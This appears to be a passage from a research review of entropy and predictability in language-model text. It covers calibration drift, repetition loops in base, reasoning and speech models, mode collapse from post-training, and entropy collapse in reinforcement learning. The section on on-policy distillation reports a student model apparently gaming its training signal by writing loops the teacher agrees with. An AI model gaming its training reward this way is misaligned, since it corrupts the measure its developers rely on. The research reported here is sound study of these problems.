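Larger models did only slightly better on prose. The calibration error, which is the gap between average entropy and average log loss, shrank roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts the error by only about 11% on prose, but by about half on code. The two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved faster with size, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. Cao and colleagues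 suspect the faster improvement comes from changes in training data, especially a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text. They couldn't check, because only Pythia's developers published their training details.

Individual texts can also move in the opposite direction from the average. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from one Qwen2.5 model by entropy and printed examples. The high-entropy excerpts were gibberish, and those in the middle read well. The low-entropy ones included a numbered list of tropical storms that kept going and an encyclopedia entry about an episode of the television series *The Office*. The entry's entropy was 0.068 nats (about 0.1 bits) per token. Cao and colleagues describe such excerpts as either repetitive or copied from the training data. Free sampling therefore sometimes produces very predictable text, and memorised text can be as predictable as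 a loop without repeating anything.

### Why a small error can grow, and in which direction

A model can predict single tokens very well and still drift over a long text. Training always gives it human text to continue, but when it generates, it has to continue its own. Braverman and colleagues proved a limit on the damage, which Cao and colleagues summarise roughly as follows. If a model's predictions are within ε of the truth, measured by KL divergence, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by as much as

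ε + √(εt).

When ε is 0.01, the permitted gap is 0.11 at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth and 3.17 at the thousandth. These figures leave out constants, and the original bound also grows with vocabulary size. Because ε is under a square root, making the model four times as accurate only about halves the permitted gap later in the text.

Braverman and colleagues show how such a gap could arise by imagining a model that writes exactly as people do but has a small chance at every token of switching permanently to random words. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000, human text has 3 bits of entropy per token, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The flaw adds at most about 0.0014 bits per token to the model's log loss, so it would barely affect training. But by the thousandth token, 63% of the model's texts have switched to random words, and average entropy is about 11 bits per token.

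The bound limits the size of the gap but not its direction. If the imaginary model switched to repeating one word forever, its log loss would be just as good, but its average entropy at the thousandth token would fall to about 1.1 bits. So in theory, a well-trained base model could drift toward text it finds easy to predict. Researchers found the upward drift by measurement, and it needs a separate explanation.

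Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause it. In their simplified version, a model learns by counting m tokens of training text, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It writes normally until it happens to produce a token it saw only once in training. After that it is off track for good, with entropy higher by a fixed amount C. If the chance of such a token at each step is q, and q is small, average entropy at step t is about

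H₀ + qtC,

where H₀ is the normal entropy. With q at one in 10,000 and C at 5 bits, entropy is about half a bit too high by the thousandth token.

More training data helps only slowly, because q shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). When α is close to 1, as it is for word frequencies in prose, the exponent is close to zero. More data makes some rare words familiar but introduces new ones almost as fast. Cao and colleagues measured α at 1.114 for the stories and 1.5 for the code, which gives predicted exponents of −0.10 and −0.33, both near the measured values. For Wikipedia, α was 0.918, so the formula predicts that errors grow slightly with scale, which the newer families didn't show. Three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation, as Cao and colleagues say, but it does account for the difference between prose and code.

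### Where low surprise comes from

If a model trained only on likelihood and sampled without modification produces text that drifts toward higher surprise, the familiar blandness of generated text must come from something added later. The obvious candidates are truncated sampling, low temperature and post-training.

Truncation removes the least likely tokens, the tail, before each draw. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over 1,000 others. Each of those others has a surprisal of 14.3 bits, so the tail contributes about a third of the average surprisal of 2.17 bits, even though a tail token is drawn only one time in twenty. Nucleus sampling with p at 0.95 removes all 1,000 and rescales the other four probabilities to sum to 1. Average surprisal under the original probabilities drops to 1.53 bits. The program truncates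 at every token, so the reductions add up, and the text is less likely to reach a strange context that would raise surprisal later.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason why truncation works so well. A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tokens that could never come next in real text. They proved that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that all the remaining tokens could really occur.

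Truncation reduces variety. If the 5% in the example was accurate, human writers use one of those 1,000 words one time in twenty, but the truncated model never does. Cao and colleagues measure variety by log loss on human text, which becomes infinite if the text contains even one word the truncated model has given zero probability. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that a fixed k doesn't suit every context. Forty tokens may be far too few where hundreds of words would fit, and too many where only one or two would.

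Lowering the temperature reduces entropy and raises log loss, as in the tea and coffee example. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that entropy and log loss met at a similar temperature for small and large models. This fits their finding that increasing model size does little to reduce drift.

Post-training changes the model itself, raising the probability of responses like those that developers demonstrate or reward and lowering the probability of others. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives more predictable text because the probabilities are sharper. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, like low temperature, reduced entropy and raised log loss, leaving the largest instruction-tuned models with entropy below their log loss. Those models assign higher probability to their own text than to human text, partly because they had become worse at predicting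 human text. Llama 3 was an exception. Tuning seemed to make its calibration worse in the usual direction, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the software that splits its text into tokens.

The instruction-tuning result supports the claim that a tuned model's output is too predictable. But it is an average over whole texts, so it doesn't show whether the output becomes more predictable as the model reads more of its own text.

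Readers' tastes may also push developers toward less surprising text. Basu and colleagues built a decoder called Mirostat that holds surprisal near a target by adjusting k, the number of candidate tokens, at each step. It lowers k when the last token was more surprising than the target and raises k when it was less surprising. They then asked 43 people to rate texts with average surprisals of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits. The 3-bit texts got the best ratings, and more than half the raters took them for human writing. Yet a real human text averaged about 5.3 bits under the same small GPT-2. A weak model finds human text harder to predict than a strong one does, so the gap is weak evidence about human taste in general. Still, tuning a generator to please readers can leave its output well below the surprisal of real text.

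### Matching the entropy of human text

The usual remedies all reduce variety to gain stability, but Cao and colleagues proved that this tradeoff isn't necessary in principle. Their method lowers the probability of candidate tokens whose continuations would have high entropy, by an amount fitted to human text. If other models can predict that future entropy accurately, the resulting model is nearly calibrated and has a log loss no higher than the original model's. The method is impractical as written because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

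Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, made a similar idea practical. Their decoder, EPIC, multiplies each token's probability by exp(−αH), where H is the expected entropy of the next few tokens if that one is chosen, and then rescales. (This α is a fitted setting, unrelated to the exponent for word frequencies.) For example, if two tokens are equally likely but the next four tokens would have 8 nats of total entropy after the first and 12 after the second, the first gets 69% of their combined probability when α is 0.2, the largest value in the experiments. To save time, EPIC computes H only for the few tokens that could still be sampled.

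EPIC kept entropy close to the target, while top-k, top-p and a related method called min-p consistently missed it. An AI judge preferred EPIC's stories to min-p's 58% of the time, and EPIC's stories varied about as much as human-written ones. Accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems was 85.4% with EPIC and 79.3% with greedy decoding. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/82, so the sample may have been as small as 82 problems and EPIC's lead as small as five problems.

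A decoder that favours tokens with predictable futures resembles active predictability seeking, at least within a text. But Ahmed and Singh set the strength of this preference, α, so that the model's entropy matches that of human text, and in some domains the best value is negative, which favours *less* predictable futures. A base model that learned the same correction in training would avoid tokens that make its later text too unpredictable, and an observer might mistake this for a preference for predictable text. But the correction would not push the model's entropy below the human level.

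Text can have the same average entropy as human text without being humanlike. For example, a model could match the average by looping half the time and writing gibberish the other half. *When Less is More* (2026) uses a finer measure, which tracks whether tokens are more surprising where the model is less certain. In human text, surprise rose almost one for one with uncertainty, with a slope of 0.971. The link was weaker in text from Falcon-7B, a small model, than in text from GPT-4o. This measure first subtracts each text's average, so it can't detect text that is too predictable throughout, and both measurements are needed.

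### How far this applies to agents

Agents mostly run on post-trained models and often sample with truncation or a low temperature. The upward drift in base models is therefore good evidence about what likelihood training does, but a poor guide to how deployed agents will behave. Cao and colleagues' tuned models are a closer match, and the largest were too predictable. But none of the four model families is recent, and their instruction tuning predates the long reinforcement learning now used to train agents.

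The texts were also short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which is less than many agents produce in a few minutes. Because of the √t in the bound, a gap too small to notice at that length could become large later. It could also level off, as surprisal did at Basu and colleagues' intermediate settings.

The biggest difference from agents is that these models continued prose and code with no tools, users or files, so their own output was the only new text they received. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how a wrong passage adds to later errors, and finds that on some tasks a reliable outside checker can slow the resulting decline in accuracy by correcting the text at intervals. A failed test or an error message might similarly slow an agent's drift toward nonsense or repetition. But tools don't always correct an agent, and if it keeps running the same command,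 the results may be as repetitive as its own text.

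## Repetition loops and their causes

A loop is about the most predictable text a model can write, and some models continue one until they run out of tokens. If models drift toward text they find easy to predict, loops are an obvious place to look for evidence. The causes that start a loop differ from those that sustain it.

### The self-reinforcement effect

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, the model wrote one sentence about the age of a lunar crater, then wrote a second sentence and repeated it over and over. In the human-written articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

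To find out why the model repeated itself, Xu and colleagues took a sentence such as "I love oranges", put up to 100 copies of it in the context, and measured the probability of each token in the next copy. They used 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, plus 1,000 strings of random tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probability then climbed almost steadily with each copy before levelling off, a pattern they call the self-reinforcement effect. The effect was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so its output is especially prone to looping.

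Random strings showed a weaker effect in that model. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested larger models and found that repetition raised the probability of even random tokens from almost 0 to nearly 1. In one example, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as the sentence "Answer is A" was repeated in the context. Even when only two neighbouring tokens stayed fixed and everything around them was random, the model gave the second token a probability of about 0.4 after the first, following several repetitions. Repetition had a stronger effect in larger models.

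Yan and colleagues trace the effect to likelihood training. They counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. A model that predicts such text well has to learn this pattern.

A perfect predictor that has seen a sentence repeated twice would expect it to be repeated again, even though people rarely repeat a sentence twice. Suppose one document in 10,000 is a single sentence repeated throughout, and that in all other documents a sentence repeats the previous one 0.02% of the time. After one repetition, the chance that the document is the repeating kind is about a third. After two, it is over 99.9%.

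Self-reinforcement also occurs with sentences that an experimenter pasted in, so it counts as passive narrowing only when the model wrote the first copies itself.

### How a model copies

Much of this copying depends on induction heads. These are a type of attention head, a component that lets a model use information from earlier positions in the text. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "South" was followed by "Crater" earlier in the text, the head makes "Crater" more likely after the next "South".

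*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and that removing them destroys most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Copying is therefore part of a useful ability. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes repetition as a runaway form of this learning from context. It also covers work on "repetition neurons", some of which detect a repeating pattern while others, nearer the output, amplify the copying.

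Copying can't be the whole explanation, because there is nothing to copy until something has repeated. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arose by themselves with loops they set up on purpose. They gave small base models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written texts and used greedy decoding, which led to repetition 82% of the time. For each loop, they then made a second prompt by writing the repeated phrase twice, and both prompts produced the same output.

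The model's internal workings differed between the two kinds of loop, though. In the spontaneous loops, its confidence was high from the first cycle and most attention heads promoted repetition. In the loops set up on purpose, its confidence started low and some heads counteracted the repetition. Two heads contributed in both cases, but in the spontaneous loops they reached full strength only after about two cycles. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts a spontaneous loop, and that the copying mechanism contributes once there is a pattern to copy.

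### Why a loop is hard to leave

As the model becomes more confident in a loop's next token, it becomes less likely to escape the loop, and the sampling method can make escape impossible. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the chance of a loop surviving is the product of the chances that each token continues it. If a repeated sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the loop has a 13% chance of lasting another 20 cycles. At 0.999 per token, the chance is 82%.

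Nucleus sampling can lock a model into a loop. With p at 0.9, it discards all other tokens once one has a probability of 0.9 or more, so that token is certain to be chosen. If this happens at every position in the repeated sentence, the model can only repeat the sentence again. Chen and Wang repeated sentences up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages stayed locked through the last ten copies. None locked when they sampled from the full distribution.

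A loop that continues until the length limit is not necessarily locked. When two of the models wrote structured text such as tables and lists at temperature 0.6, with no truncation, 53 and 40 of 360 outputs looped until they reached the limit. At temperature 1, the numbers were 24 and 0. Chen and Wang also report loops in models' reasoning and tool calls.

Software can break a repetition loop by penalizing repeated text, but a widely used penalty called DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Derivations often need to repeat expressions, and DRY penalizes that repetition too.

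### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and loops are common in those chains. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how these loops start. The researchers tested nine open models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to about 30,000 tokens per answer. The researchers counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

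Several of the models were students, trained on reasoning written by a stronger teacher model. The table gives results for two families at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

| Model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| Same family, 7 billion | 49% |
| Same family, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
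| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues suspected that the students loop because of what they failed to learn. Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 models were exceptions, because they often solved an easy problem and then got stuck repeating that they were about to give the answer.

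In one problem, twelve letters are paired at random into two-letter words, and the solver must answer a question about the word that comes last alphabetically. The small student counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both models continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. Another model, GPT-5, judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful insight.

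### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues explain this kind of loop with a proposition. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In the training data, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes an easy step that is the same in every situation, such as restating a known fact. If a learner can't tell the situations apart, likelihood training leads it to give the easy step probability p and each of the n other steps probability (1 − p)/n.

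When p is 0.3 and n is 5, the writer takes the easy step 30% of the time and makes progress the other 70%. The learner can't tell which of the five progress steps is right, and each is right in a fifth of situations, so it gives each a probability of 0.14. It gives the easy step 0.3, so greedy decoding takes that step every time. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the model loops. If n were 2, each progress step would get a probability of 0.35, and greedy decoding would try one of them instead.

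This is the clearest mechanism so far for a pull toward what is easy to predict. The easy step has a surprisal of 1.74 bits for the learner and the right step has 2.84 bits, so a rule that favours low surprisal picks the easy one. But the learner would not lower its loss by giving the easy step more probability than its true frequency. If it raised that step's probability to 0.5 and lowered the others to 0.1 each, its average loss would rise from 2.51 to 2.63 bits. A learner that could tell the situations apart would have a loss of only 0.88 bits, and greedy decoding would then make progress every time. The loop therefore comes from the learner's failure to tell the situations apart, combined with greedy decoding, and not from a preference for easy steps.

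To test whether real networks behave this way, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on map puzzles. In each map, a start point connects to a hub, from which five paths lead to different endpoints. The model gets a list of all the connections and has to walk from the start to a given endpoint. In the training walks, each move goes toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard choice is at the hub, because every other point has just one way forward.

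When the paths were four steps long, the models failed to learn which one to take. Under greedy decoding, many walks went back and forth between the start and the hub, and only 5.48% reached the goal, compared with the 20% expected from guessing a path. When the paths were two steps long, the models learned which one to take, the loops disappeared, and almost every walk reached the goal. Returning to the start was just as easy in both versions and just as common in the training data, so if a preference for that move had caused the loops, they should have appeared on the short paths too.

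Early in training, or with too little capacity, the models also overestimated the chance of returning to the start, which the proposition doesn't account for. This error directly favours the easy move, but it also raises the loss, so training works against it.

### What a higher temperature hides

Raising the temperature breaks up loops, which is why many developers recommend it for reasoning models.

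| Temperature | Easy step | Right step | The four wrong steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the temperature makes the loop less likely, but it never makes the right step likely. Even at an extremely high temperature, where all six options are equally probable, the right step has only a one-in-six chance.

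Pipis and colleagues measured this drawback in a version of the puzzle whose training walks sometimes included wrong paths. At temperature 1, the trained model needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal 72% of the time within a budget that was nearly always enough for the perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 students similarly wrote much longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures, even after most of the loops had gone. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it reduces looping without correcting the model's probabilities.

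### Returning to the same mistake

Another AIME problem shows a different kind of loop. The small student made an arithmetic mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, over and over. It kept attempting to solve the problem, so avoidance of a hard step doesn't explain this loop.

A second version of the puzzle reproduced the behaviour without a hard choice. Each training walk picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and went back to the hub if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by only perhaps 0.05, but they tended to be higher for the same paths on every return to the hub. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most probable path about 12 times per walk on average, and only 44% of walks reached the goal.

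The model copying its own earlier choice can't fully explain this, because its second most likely path also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time, although greedy decoding never chose it. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the network's errors are correlated over time. Because these errors were small, a higher temperature worked well, and about 99% of walks reached the goal without being longer than the training walks. Changing the training walks to favour untried paths removed the loops even under greedy decoding.

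Self-reinforcement then makes either kind of loop harder to escape. When Pipis and colleagues made one training walk in 1,000 an endless loop between the start and the hub, the model's probability of returning to the start rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those walks, the probability stayed near 0.3 or drifted down. They also had the teacher take over the student's arithmetic problem after the student had settled into its final loop. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped, although it had corrected the mistake every time when it took over at an earlier point.

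### Loops in newer and larger models

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops, including long division to hundreds of digits, logic puzzles and paradoxes. One DeepSeek student model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62% of them. Closed models looped much less. With extended reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, and nearly all of those loops were strings of digits. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures may overstate the problem in the best current systems.

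Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's figures are more mixed. In the DeepSeek family based on Qwen, the looping rate fell from 62% to 56% to 50% as models grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, while three Qwen3 models of similar sizes all had rates of about 30%. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports fewer loops in larger models, based on failed AIME answers in which the model kept returning to approaches it had already ruled out. Larger size probably reduces looping when it lets a model learn steps that a smaller one can't, which would depend on the training and the task.

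The kind of loop also depended on training. Base models and reasoning models repeated strings of digits about equally often, but base models repeated whole statements on at most 2% of problems, while several reasoning models did so on more than a third. Pipis and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reasoning models learn from text full of restatements and fresh starts, which are the easy steps that their proposed mechanism requires.

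Loops of statements often began when a model was stuck. Duan and colleagues found a cluster of words such as "But" and "Wait" just before the repetition, where the model was very uncertain about what came next. The sentences first repeated in meaning while the wording still varied. Then the wording stopped changing and entropy fell almost to zero. A detector based on the model's internal activity caught most loops in advance, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. This sequence is more consistent with a model getting stuck than with a steady drift toward predictable text.

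### When training rewards agreement on the model's own text

On-policy distillation, a training method used for several recent open models, comes close to rewarding loops. A student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its own probability for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of a student's answers containing loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during this training. In one case, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

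The teacher helped little because it conditions on the student's text and is subject to the same self-reinforcement. Sixteen repetitions cut the disagreement between the two models by a factor of 63, and the teacher continued the student's loops 93% of the time under greedy decoding. Yu and colleagues describe the student as exploiting the teacher by creating contexts in which the two models agree.

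The objective gives the student an incentive to write text on which the two models easily agree, because it averages their disagreement over text the student writes. Ordinary likelihood training doesn't depend on the model's own output in this way. But the update in these experiments credits each token only with the disagreement at that token, so an early token gets no credit for making later agreement easier. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present, but the experiments don't establish that the student pursues it. A simpler explanation is that training corrects the student very little once both models agree on a loop.

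Small changes to such training can affect how long loops last. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) compared runs that differed only in whether the objective was clipped to cap large corrections. The clipped runs produced substantially more loops that lasted to the end of the answer. The paper proposes that the cap weakens the teacher's signal for leaving a repetition. To reduce loops, *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) collects a model's own loops and trains the model to give them less probability in the same contexts.

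### Speech models that repeat and fall silent

Full-duplex speech models listen and talk at the same time, producing tokens many times a second even while the other person is speaking, so their own output soon fills much of their context. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played recorded human speech to five of these models for up to an hour. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, discard the oldest part of their context after about four minutes so that they can run indefinitely. Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of 40 runs and PersonaPlex in 90%. Both eventually produced gibberish in every run and usually had long silences as well.

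To test whether recent words reinforce themselves, the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the models' recent output. The more times they inserted it, the more often the models produced it over the next 20 seconds. The most repeated words in ordinary runs were short, common ones such as "yeah" and "okay". In PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

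The long silences mostly had a technical cause, though they resemble the dark room from active inference because a silent model's output is very predictable. In training, at least for Moshi, each sample begins with an empty memory, so the first stored entry is always available to the model. In a long conversation, the program eventually discards it. When Kim and colleagues kept that one entry, gibberish disappeared from Moshi's runs and the share of runs without a long silence rose from 0% to 67.5%. The share without repetition rose from 35% to 90%, so the missing entry contributed to the loops too.

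They then added a penalty on recently used words and an adjustment that discourages long silences. Moshi stopped repeating itself, and 92.5% of its runs had no long silence. With the same changes, PersonaPlex repeated itself in only 2.5% of runs, but it still fell silent for at least two minutes in 47.5% of runs. It usually spoke again within another minute.

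## How further training narrows what a model produces

Mode collapse makes a model's responses predictable across separate texts, whereas a loop affects only one text. For example, a hundred users who ask for a joke about coffee get much the same joke. Base models show far less mode collapse than assistants do, which suggests that post-training causes it. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and over several generations this can narrow the output too. Both kinds of training make text more predictable, but they rarely reward a model for what happens outside its own text.

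### Raters like typical text

Many assistants learn from human preferences. People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these judgements favour typical text, citing psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

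They measured this typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight on log-probability was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be easier to predict, so part of the effect may come from raters preferring clearer answers.

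To see what the bias does in training, write the reward as r_true + α log π_ref, where r_true is the real quality of an answer and α is the weight on typicality. With a reference penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so among them the model raises the reference probabilities to the power γ, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a model that wrote "tea" 90% of the time now writes it 98.8% of the time. If β is a fifth of α, the model writes "coffee" about once in 530,000 attempts.

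The formula gives the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer. With these values, the bias could easily explain why a model names the same US state every time, but not why it keeps writing the same story.

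Even so, training can lead to low surprisal this way. Raters prefer predictable text, and training passes their preference on to the model. This preference applies to the model's answers, and the reward doesn't depend on how easy the user's next message is to predict.

Users can recover much of the lost variety by asking for it. Verbalized sampling replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. In one example, the direct prompt produced the same pun about a mugged coffee five times, while the new prompt produced five different jokes. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Asking for probabilities may add little. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. *No Single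 Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does no better than asking for many answers.

Without such a prompt, the range of outputs can collapse almost completely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the leading option scored over 14 nats above its rivals, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

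### The same answers from different models

Different models also tend to give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's own answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page.

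These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers score when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests on unrelated topics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than this comparison group.

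Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither study collected human answers, so it is unclear how often people given the same request would write about rivers. The typicality formula would predict some agreement between models, because base models trained on similar text have similar most likely answers, and sharpening makes those answers even more likely. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output may also contribute.

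### Which stage does the narrowing

Preference training is not always the main cause of the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released every stage of training. The Think version learns to reason at length before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

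| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while imitating reasoning written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's first checkpoint and regained variety when it trained on examples from more sources, which is why its first loss of variety looks smaller. This is good evidence that the range of training examples affects variety. Imitation is ordinary likelihood training, so Think's output narrowed because its training text lacked variety.

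Models differ in which stage of training narrows their output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which preference training reduced diversity but imitation did not. It also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, some models produce more varied output than the data they should match.

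Part of the loss of variety also comes from removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the drop on one programming benchmark to narrowing among correct answers, compared with 83.4% on a test of following instructions. Answers can also converge in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. When Think wrote stories, its score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A token-by-token measure of surprisal could miss this convergence.

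Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore variety on their own, because switching off Think's reasoning didn't. However, they didn't ask the models for lists of answers, and the results with verbalized sampling suggest that such prompts recover a good deal of the lost variety.

### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can also narrow what a model produces. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how this process can lead to entropy collapse, in which the model's entropy falls to a very low level. The paper identifies the tokens in these better attempts as the main cause. In models whose entropy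 fell further, confidence also matched accuracy less closely.

A small example shows why correct answers narrow along with wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Both methods earn a reward of 1. In a simple version of the training, each option has its own adjustable score, and each update changes that score by an amount proportional to

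p × (r − r̄),

where p is the option's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward. The first update raises A's score by 0.15 units and B's by 0.10, because the model tries A more often. A's lead grows, so the next update favours it even more. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it uses A on about 82% of attempts and B on 17%.

The best policy under a reference penalty would have kept the two methods in their original ratio of three to two, since they earn the same reward. At 99% accuracy, that would leave 1.04 bits of entropy over the three options, compared with 0.74 bits in the example. The extra narrowing comes from how the model learns, not from the reward.

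Remedies that target this mechanism seem to work better than general ones. *UloRL* (2025) found that entropy rose during training when it left out tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with high confidence. Sampling at a higher temperature only postpones the collapse, according to work discussed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a fixed entropy bonus isn't enough either.

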